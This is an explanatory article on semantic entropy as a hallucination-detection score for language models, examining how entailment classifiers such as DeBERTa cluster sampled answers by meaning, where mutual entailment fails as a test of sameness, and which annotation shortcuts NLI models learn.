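# How reliable are entailment models as judges of meaning in uncertainty estimation?

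## What does an entailment model do in semantic entropy?

Semantic entropy is a score for how uncertain a large language model is about its answer to a question. To compute it, a program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. A high score means the model may be making up its answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) revised it.

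*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts ways of estimating a model's uncertainty into four families: asking the model how confident it is, reading its token probabilities or internal states, measuring how similar repeated answers are, and clustering repeated answers by meaning. Semantic entropy belongs to the last family. It usually uses a second, much smaller model, called an entailment model, to decide which answers mean the same thing. The entailment model does this by predicting whether one text follows from another. The entropy formula takes the resulting groups as given, so the entailment model's mistakes carry over into the score.

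### Why count meanings instead of word sequences

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The standard measure of how spread out these probabilities are is their entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x),$$

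where $x$ is the question and $s$ runs over the possible answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it is highest when many answers are equally likely.

Now take a model that answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" nearly as often. It varies its words and not its answer, and nobody would call it unsure about the capital of France. Entropy over word sequences nevertheless treats the two phrasings as rivals, and so overstates the uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?":

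| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| Probability 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| Probability 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over word sequences | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Treating the three answers as separate gives an entropy of −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94 in both columns. In the second column, "Paris" and "It's Paris" share a meaning, so we add their probabilities. This leaves one meaning at 0.9 and another at 0.1, and grouping the two answers lowers the entropy to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33.

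### The classifier

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying the relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true, and neutral otherwise.

Classifiers learn this from labelled examples, and the most important dataset here is MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built it from sentences in ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. They showed each sentence to a crowd worker, who wrote one new sentence that was definitely correct given the original, one that might be, and one that definitely wasn't. This produced 433,000 pairs. In one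 pair, labelled as entailment, the premise is that a flight controller received a third transmission from an aircraft at 8:34, and the hypothesis is that the controller got a third transmission. The hypothesis doesn't entail the premise, because it doesn't give the time. Since entailment can hold in only one direction, semantic entropy has to test for it in both.

The usual classifier is DeBERTa, a Transformer (the standard neural network design for language) that represents each word with two vectors, one for its content and one for its position relative to other words (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). He and colleagues trained it to fill in hidden words in about 78 gigabytes of text. Further training on MNLI, or fine-tuning, turns it into an entailment model, and the large version then labels 91.1% of MNLI's development pairs correctly. Both semantic entropy papers give this model's size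 as 1.5 billion parameters, which appears to be a mistake, because He and colleagues report that figure for a separate version with 48 layers, twice as many as the large one. More importantly, the 91.1% is for the kind of sentence MNLI contains, and none of its ten genres consists of quiz questions with short answers attached, which is what semantic entropy gives the classifier.

DeBERTa is old for the field, but researchers still use it. CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy*, a documentation page for its uncertainty toolkit, lists the MNLI version as the default. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (November 2026) uses the same model for clustering. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses another MNLI-trained classifier, RoBERTa-large, but only because DeBERTa would not run in its software environment.

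### How the clustering works

Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers to each question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. Temperature controls how readily the model picks tokens other than the most likely one. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, treat it as the model's best answer, and mark it right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues also chose ten samples, because more added little, but they got their best results at temperature 0.5. Lower temperatures gave too little variety, and higher ones gave less accurate answers.

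The program then puts the question in front of every answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it does entail the full sentence. The classifier receives two of these question-and-answer strings, joined by a separator, and returns one of the three labels. The program then swaps the strings and runs the classifier again. Under this test, called bidirectional entailment, two answers count as equivalent only if both runs return entailment. Implementations differ slightly in how they decide that a run returns entailment. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires the probability of entailment to exceed 0.5 in each direction, which is slightly stricter than requiring entailment to be the most likely of the three labels.

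Ten answers make 45 pairs, and testing every pair both ways would take 90 runs. The clustering algorithm usually needs far fewer:

1. The first answer opens a cluster.
2. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster.
3. If the answer passes the two-way test with one of those members, it joins that cluster.
4. If it passes with none, it opens a cluster of its own.

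Suppose the answers are, in order, "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" and "The capital is Paris". The second joins the first one's cluster, and "London" starts a new one. The program adds the fourth to the first cluster because it passes the entailment test with "Paris", without comparing it with "It's Paris".

Skipping that comparison is safe only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning should be transitive, but a classifier's outputs may not be. Suppose it labels A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C. If B comes first, all three answers end up in one cluster. If A comes first, B joins it, but C is compared only with A and gets its own cluster. The entropy of the same three answers therefore depends on their order. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order of comparison might affect the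 clusters, although they noticed no problem when they inspected the outputs.

Semantic entropy can be computed with different entailment models. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Their prompt gives it the question and two answers, and asks whether the first semantically entails the second. A general-purpose model used this way is called an LLM judge. For the very short answers in their experiment on biographies, they went back to DeBERTa. Because it missed some entailments, they also loosened the rule, so that two answers counted as equivalent if either entailed the other and neither direction was classified as a contradiction. Papers that report "semantic entropy" can therefore differ in both the entailment model and the test for equivalence.

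### From clusters to a score

Once the answers are in clusters, the rest is arithmetic. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x).$$

In practice nobody can list every possible answer, so the calculation uses only the sampled ones. Length causes a further difficulty. Each extra token multiplies in another factor below one, so a long answer gets a tiny probability whatever it says. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them up. Call the adjusted value $\tilde p(s \mid x)$. These values no longer behave like proper probabilities and can add up to more than one, so the final step rescales them over the $K$ clusters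 $C_1, \dots, C_K$ found in the sample:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x), \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde p(s \mid x)}.$$

This is the probability-weighted version. The 2023 paper instead took a plain average of $-\log P(C_i \mid x)$ over the clusters, which counts a rare cluster as heavily as a common one. For the second set of answers in the table, the plain average would be 1.30 before grouping and 1.20 after, so recognising the paraphrase hardly changes the score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that the weighted formula gives much better results.

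Some commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues define discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the share of samples in each cluster. If $n_i$ of the $M$ samples fall in cluster $C_i$,

$$SE_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{M}\,\log \frac{n_i}{M}.$$

Ten samples with five "Paris", four "It's Paris" and one "London" give shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and again a score of 0.33. The highest possible score for ten samples is log 10, or 2.30, reached when every answer is in its own cluster. Some papers divide by that maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performs about as well as the weighted one. The discrete version also depends more on the entailment model, because for a given set of samples its score is determined only by the cluster sizes.

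### What the score can and cannot detect

Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This is a narrower category than "hallucination", a word people use for almost any false output. Their example is a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a model asked for the capital of Canada answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Correct clustering finds three meanings, with shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and a discrete entropy of 1.04. The entropy is high and the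 answers are wrong, but the calculation doesn't use the fact that the capital is Ottawa.

Researchers test such a score by checking whether wrong answers tend to get higher values than right ones. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over word sequences. GPT-3.5 did the clustering in those experiments, so the result is good evidence for grouping by meaning but little evidence about DeBERTa.

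Kuhn and colleagues did use DeBERTa, and their margin was smaller. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 for a model with 30 billion parameters, against 0.80 for length-normalised entropy over word sequences. The two margins are hard to compare, since the 2023 experiments used shorter answers and the older formula, and OATML says that software bugs also made the earlier results much worse than they should have been. Most of semantic entropy's performance on TriviaQA came from the entailment model's grouping, since counting clusters alone reached an AUROC of 0.79. Ten answers to the same question formed 3.89 clusters on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right.

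The method is not designed to catch consistent errors. If the model answers "Toronto" every time, there is one cluster and the entropy is zero, however good the classifier. Farquhar makes this point in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), and adds that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. The paper checks whether the answers share a meaning with Kuhn and colleagues' entailment test, so the count of errors that semantic entropy must miss also depends on an entailment model.

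This problem also partly affects longer texts, where a model that has made one false claim can go on to make others quite confidently. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked at false claims that come directly after another false claim in the same response. Across four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on these follow-up claims than on the false claim that started the run, and the follow-ups were almost four times as common.

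### False splits and false merges

Consistent errors are a limit of the method itself, and a perfect entailment model would not remove them. The entailment model also makes two kinds of mistakes of its own. It can put two answers with the same meaning in different clusters (a false split) or two answers with different meanings in one cluster (a false merge).

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a split. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The program put the year and the full date in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. The two-way test worked as designed, since the full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date. For most people asking the question, though, the answers would be the same. OATML describes a merge in which the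 question was what encephalitis is an inflammation of. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as having the same meaning, although they are different answers to that question.

The two mistakes push the score in opposite directions. In the table above, separating "Paris" from "It's Paris" would raise the second set's score back to 0.94, making a model with a settled answer look unsure. Merging "Paris" with "Rome" would lower the first set's score from 0.94 to 0.33, the same score as the model that only varied its phrasing.

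## Is mutual entailment the same as having the same meaning?

In the BSkyB example, the entailment labels were correct, and a better entailment model would still have separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". This raises the question of whether even a perfect entailment model would group answers in the way an uncertainty score needs.

### The argument for the test

Both semantic entropy papers rely on the same three premises:

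1. Sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (every answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A) and transitive. Any relation with these properties sorts answers into groups that do not overlap.
2. Two statements mean the same if and only if each entails the other.
3. If an answer is too short to be a statement, the question supplies what is missing.

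Treating a high score as a sign of ignorance requires a fourth premise, that a model lacks the information to answer a question correctly when its answers differ in meaning.

The second premise looks strong if entailment is defined as in formal logic, where one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is. Two statements then entail each other when they are true in exactly the same worlds. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so a perfectly logical classifier would produce the same clusters whatever order the answers came in. Mutual entailment is also stricter than similarity. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, point out that two things can be similar without having the same meaning. For example, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share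 almost every word, but neither entails the other.

However, a strictly logical classifier would put the wrong answers "7 × 8 = 54" and "7 × 8 = 58" in the same cluster. Neither is true in any possible world, so by the definition each entails the other.

NLI research mostly uses a looser definition of entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, trace it to a 2006 benchmark, where one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. This definition avoids the arithmetic problem but no longer guarantees that entailment is transitive. For example, if Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety is certainly a bird, and if Tweety is a bird, then Tweety can probably fly, but penguins can't fly.

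### Answers that differ only in detail

For the BSkyB question, Farquhar and colleagues show three sampled answers, one with the year and two with the full date. Those three alone would have a discrete semantic entropy of 0.64. Entropy over word sequences, the cruder method, produced no false alarm for this question.

The experiment applied two standards of sameness. To grade the model's answer, GPT-4 judged whether it meant the same as the reference answer "within the context of the question". In this case, one of those two answers gave the year and the other gave the full date. To cluster the samples, GPT-3.5 judged whether one answer entailed another. The year and the full date could therefore count as the same answer in grading but as different answers in clustering.

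Many factual questions allow this kind of variation. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) generated coarser versions of the correct answers to 12,452 questions about people, places and works, which gave an average of 2.9 acceptable answers per question. For example, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England are all correct answers to the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, but strict mutual entailment puts each in a separate cluster.

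The same paper gives a related example in which the answers do conflict. Asked when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT answered 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958 in different samples. The year is correct, but these answers get the highest entropy that three answers can have, just as 1912, 1958 and 1987 would. That is appropriate if the user needs the exact date, but misleading if the user wants to know roughly how old Bils is.

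Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, conclude that entailment is the wrong relation and propose asking whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. As evidence, they report that entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, and 0.27 to 1,000 pairs that matched a correct full sentence with the bare answer from the dataset.

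These numbers count against current classifiers, but they don't show that mutual entailment is the wrong relation to use. One of the paper's examples pairs "It is Paris." with "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Given the question, each entails the other, so a perfect entailment model would put them in the same cluster. The BSkyB example supports the conclusion better because its labels are right but the clusters are still unhelpful.

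### A looser rule

One remedy is to keep the entailment model but loosen the rule for deciding that two answers have the same meaning. The usual, strict rule requires entailment in both directions, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) follows earlier work in using it. Farquhar and colleagues used a looser "non-defeating" rule for biographies, which requires entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither.

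| Labels in the two directions | Example | Strict rule | Non-defeating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | "Paris" and "It's Paris" | Same | Same |
| Entailment, neutral | "1 October 1998" and "1998" | Different | Same |
| Neutral, neutral | "A camel" and "a scorpion", as examples of desert animals | Different | Different |
| Contradiction in either direction | "Paris" and "Rome" | Different | Different |

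The two rules disagree only in the second row, where the BSkyB answers fall. The non-defeating rule also compensates for a classifier that misses entailments. If a classifier recognised 90% of true entailments, called the rest neutral, and made its mistakes independently in the two directions, the strict rule would keep 81% of true paraphrases together and the non-defeating rule would keep 99%.

The non-defeating rule makes more false merges than the strict rule. If the same classifier wrongly reports entailment for 5% of unrelated texts and otherwise answers neutral, the strict rule merges about one unrelated pair in 400 and the non-defeating rule merges almost one in ten. The non-defeating rule would make some false merges even with perfect labels. Inflammation of the brain is inflammation of part of the central nervous system, so the rule can lead to the encephalitis mistake from the previous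 section.

Replacing the yes-or-no test with a graded score still requires a choice about whether a missing detail changes the meaning. Wullschleger and colleagues estimate equivalence as the geometric mean of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. If a full date entails a year with probability 0.99 and the year entails the date with probability 0.02, the score is √(0.99 × 0.02), or about 0.14. This low score counts the missing day and month as a difference in meaning, as the strict rule does.

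### Why tolerance breaks transitivity

If we add a fourth sample, "1958", to the three birthdays, it matches each full date under the non-defeating rule, because each date entails it. The full dates don't match one another, because they contradict one another. The relation is therefore no longer transitive, although every entailment label is correct.

No clustering can be consistent with all of these judgements, because putting "1958" in the same cluster as both 22 March and 19 May also puts the two birthdays together. The algorithm from the previous section compares each new answer with a cluster's first member, so its result depends on when "1958" appears. The four answers form one cluster if "1958" comes first and three if it comes last.

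Any tolerance for small differences causes the same problem. If dates one year apart count as a match, then 1998 matches 1999 and 1999 matches 2000, but 1998 does not match 2000. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that the order of answers might matter, and attributed this to the classifier, which is slightly "soft" and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. The dates example shows that a tolerant rule can make the order matter even when no classifier is involved.

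*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) handles non-transitive judgements by linking every pair of answers that a language model judges similar and treating each connected chain as a cluster, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. But one vague answer can link any number of conflicting ones. For example, "1958" would always put the three birthdays in a single cluster, giving an entropy of zero.

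### Hedges and refusals

The strict rule can separate answers that differ only in how much confidence they express. "It's Paris" and "It's probably Paris, but I'm not certain" name the same city, but the second asserts less and does not entail the first, so the rule puts them in different clusters. Someone who wants to know which city the model names would group them together, while someone interested in its expressed confidence would keep them apart. If all ten samples were hedged in the same way, they would form one cluster with an entropy of zero, even though each expresses doubt. Farquhar and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give long and heavily hedged answers, and they avoided much of the problem by asking for as few words as possible.

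Refusals cause a worse problem. "I don't know" and "I have no information about that" mean nearly the same thing, so a good entailment model might well put ten refusals in one cluster. The uncertainty score would then be zero, the same as for a model that confidently gives the same answer every time. For their biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a rule that bypasses the clusters and sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". The rule is sensible, but it matches words rather than meanings, so a model that correctly and repeatedly says *Beowulf*'s author is unknown would also get the maximum score.

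### Questions with several right answers

The fourth premise, that different meanings indicate ignorance, fails when a question has more than one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. If a model answers "camel", "scorpion" and "fennec fox", the variety may reflect extensive knowledge of deserts. The three answers differ in meaning, and an entailment model correctly treats them as different.

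Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions to measure the effect. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one leaves out information needed to answer it. They then rejected the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five language models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on questions with several.

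The entailment model does not seem to be the main reason semantic entropy did worse when several answers were acceptable. All 16 methods in the study did worse in that case. The score for the answer's plain probability, which involves no clustering, fell from 0.580 to 0.417, almost exactly as much as the score for semantic entropy.

The alternative that Hoche and colleagues propose also has this difficulty. They train their comparison model on the assumption that all correct answers to a question share one meaning. That works for the BSkyB dates, but it would also make "camel" and "scorpion" equivalent. Grouping those two because both are correct requires knowing which answers are correct, and the uncertainty score is needed because that isn't known.

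Questions with missing information are a problem for the third premise, that the question supplies the context. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* gives the example "Where is Rochester?", which could refer to any of more than 20 places in the United States. "In New York" and "in Minnesota" can both be true because they can refer to different Rochesters. A high uncertainty score is useful here, but the right response is to ask the user which one they mean. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed questions of this kind with ordinary ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444.

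### People disagree about entailment too

Entailment labels are often less clear than in the examples so far. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five NLI datasets and showed every pair to 50 people. Each person rated the second sentence, given the first, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

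They tested whether the disagreement was noise around one true answer or a split between distinct camps. For each pair, they fitted two statistical models to most of the ratings, one with a single peak and one that could have several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single peak, but in 20% of pairs a second group accounted for more than a fifth of the weight in the fitted model. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. More ratings would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the word means.

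Extra context did not reduce disagreement either. In a smaller experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people saw single words, 0.41 when they saw sentences and 0.56 when they saw a whole paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory, since longer texts also take more effort to rate. A paragraph also differs from a question as context, because a question can narrow down what matters.

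Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected even more labels per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from MNLI and SNLI, an older dataset based on image captions. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and the second says the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral.

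The classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested were right about 90% of the time where people agreed most and about 50% of the time where they agreed least. The low figure is partly due to the labels, which can change depending on who is asked. When a separate group of 100 people labelled a sample of the MNLI pairs, their majority label matched the first group's only 86% of the time.

Neither study gives a disagreement rate for semantic entropy. ChaosNLI contains difficult pairs by design, and hardly anyone would disagree about whether "Paris" and "Rome" mean the same thing. But when half of readers see an entailment and half don't, there is no correct cluster beyond what a majority vote decides, and a perfect score against one annotator's clusters would partly measure agreement with that person's reading. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that NLI should treat such variation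 as a normal feature of language. It proposes writing out the possible readings first and then classifying each one separately.

### Letting the question set the level of detail

Defenders of clustering have a good reply to much of this, which is that a test of sameness only has to suit the question, and people routinely choose a suitable level of detail without a theory of meaning. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* observes that George Washington was born in Virginia, in the United States and on Earth, but that only the first is a very useful answer. Similarly, "1799" is a better answer to when he died than "the second millennium".

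Several papers treat sameness of meaning as a choice. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation that groups outputs by meaning as defined from outside the model, whether by entailment, a language model's judgement or a similarity score. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) lets users define equivalence to suit their needs, and *Intent Factored Generation* uses a prompt to set the standard for each task.

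Fixing the level of detail can also restore transitivity. If only the year matters, a program can reduce every answer to its year and group answers with the same year. All four answers about Bils then form one cluster, and so do the BSkyB answers, regardless of their order. Answers that are vaguer than the chosen level, such as "the late 1950s", still don't clearly belong to any cluster.

But this test differs from mutual entailment, even when the question is put in front of each answer. "BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998" still doesn't entail the full date, even if the user clearly wants only the year. Often it's unclear how much detail the user needs. The same question could come from someone writing a pub quiz, who can ignore the day, or from a lawyer checking a contract, who can't.

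When nobody can say which level of detail is right, a program can look for a level on which the samples agree. Yona and colleagues ask a language model to state what the sampled answers have in common or, if they share nothing meaningful, to say that it doesn't know. For Bils, this should give "1958". Across their questions, the method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average when less specific correct answers also counted. The user gets a vaguer answer, but can see how vague it is and decide whether a year is enough.

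## Which shortcuts do entailment models learn from their training data?

In most of the examples so far, the entailment labels were right and the problem was the rule that turned labels into clusters. Entailment models also get labels wrong, and many of their mistakes follow a pattern. A classifier learns whatever features predict the label in its training examples, including features that have little to do with entailment. These shortcuts also work on test examples from the same source, so a high benchmark score can hide them.

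Researchers have mostly studied these shortcuts on sentence pairs from NLI datasets, or on pairs built to resemble them, rather than on answers sampled from a language model. Their results suggest how clustering might go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

### How crowd workers wrote the examples

SNLI, released in 2015, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. As with MNLI, crowd workers wrote a true, a possible and a false sentence for each source sentence, but in SNLI the source sentences were all photo captions.

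The SNLI instructions gave workers an example caption about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the false one had the pets sitting on a couch. Sentences like these are quicker to write with a formula, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) identifies several that workers seem to have used. For a true sentence, they made the caption vaguer, changing "dog" to "animal" or an exact number to "some". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose. For a false one, they added a negation or said that somebody was asleep.

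Annotation artifacts are patterns in the written sentences that make their labels easier to guess. For example, one caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Annotators wrote that at least three people are on the dock (entailment), that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for any of the sticks (contradiction). Someone who had never seen the caption could make a good guess at each label. Sentence length is another artifact. In SNLI, about half of the written sentences with five or fewer tokens are entailments, and half of those with at least 12 are neutral.

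### Guessing the label from one sentence

To measure how much the artifacts give away, researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses alone and never show it the premises. Such a hypothesis-only classifier can't be judging entailment, because entailment is a relation between two texts. Without artifacts, it should do about as well as always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier that looks at words and short word sequences, while Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network. Both did much better than that baseline:

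| Test data | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Some shortcuts rely on single words. In the SNLI sentences that Poliak and colleagues examined, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". Sentences with "instrument" were usually entailments, and those with "tall" were usually neutral. MNLI has its own telltale words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 79% of MNLI training hypotheses with "never" are contradictions, as are 85% of those with "None".

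These results show that the datasets contain clues, but they don't prove that a classifier given both sentences relies on them, since it may also have learned to compare the sentences properly. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. On MNLI pairs from the genres it had trained on, the best of three ordinary NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

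Those models predate the large pretrained Transformers that semantic entropy uses. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, counting a pair as hard if every telltale phrase in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. On MNLI, the older model InferSent scored 92.7% on easy pairs and 54.4% on hard ones. RoBERTa, a close relative of DeBERTa, scored 96.5% and 81.4%. Pretraining therefore reduced the gap from 38 points to 15. Some of the remaining gap may come from bad labels. In one hard SNLI example, the caption describes a bare-chested man and the hypothesis describes a gentleman with "no chest hair". The pair is labeled entailment, but a bare-chested man can have chest hair.

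In semantic entropy, each answer is the hypothesis in one run of the classifier and the premise in the other, so a word that the classifier associates with a particular label can affect the result if it appears in either answer. Suppose the question is how many moons Venus has, and two samples are "None" and "Zero". When "None" is in the hypothesis, the word counts as evidence for contradiction. Under the strict rule, one wrong label is enough to separate the answers, but a false merge requires a wrong entailment label in both directions, so this shortcut should cause more false splits than false merges. The non-defeating rule wouldn't help, because it also rejects any pair with a contradiction.

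The question, which the program puts in front of every answer, can also contain telltale words. For "Which US president never married?", every hypothesis would contain "never". If that word had the same effect as in MNLI, the classifier would lean towards contradiction for every pair of answers, and negative questions would get higher uncertainty scores whether or not the model could answer them correctly. But repeating the question also makes the two texts look very alike, which pushes the classifier towards entailment.

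### Mistaking shared words for entailment

A sentence that reuses the words of another often does follow from it. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers had turned this tendency into a rule, and built a test set called HANS to find out. It has 30,000 pairs, made from templates, and covers three versions of the rule. For half of the pairs the rule gives the right label, and for the other half it gives the wrong one. The table shows the results for BERT, a Transformer that came out before DeBERTa, after training on MNLI:

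| Shortcut | Example where it fails | Accuracy where it works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

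HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would get 50%. The same model scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

MNLI has few training examples that would teach a classifier not to rely on the lexical overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the rule and 261 that violate it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can get those right by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

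The HANS sentences are odd, and crowd workers got only 76% right, although three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on both labels (75% for entailment and 77% for non-entailment), whereas BERT nearly always answered entailment, as we would expect if it relied on a shortcut.

The lexical overlap rule is the most dangerous of the three for clustering. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Each sentence contains all the words of the other, so the rule predicts entailment in both directions and the two-way test doesn't catch the mistake. A classifier with this shortcut would put "Prussia defeated France" and "France defeated Prussia" in the same cluster.

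The subsequence and constituent shortcuts only apply from a longer sentence to a shorter one. In the other direction, the hypothesis has extra words, and if the classifier returns neutral, the strict rule keeps the answers apart. The non-defeating rule would merge them because it needs only one entailment. This is a reason to prefer the strict rule, but only if the classifier's labels can be wrong.

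A wrong label might occasionally help. BERT was right on only 8% of the pairs in which an adverb such as "probably" should have blocked the entailment. A classifier that ignores "probably" would be more likely to group "It's probably Paris" with "It's Paris", and someone who only wants to know the city would prefer that grouping.

### Changing the wording

Classifiers can also make the opposite error and treat two texts with the same meaning differently. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, measured this for six classifiers trained on MNLI, including three sizes of DeBERTa. For pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly, they asked a language model, Flan-T5-XL, to rephrase the hypothesis without changing its meaning. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" might become "The sweat had built up on his face".

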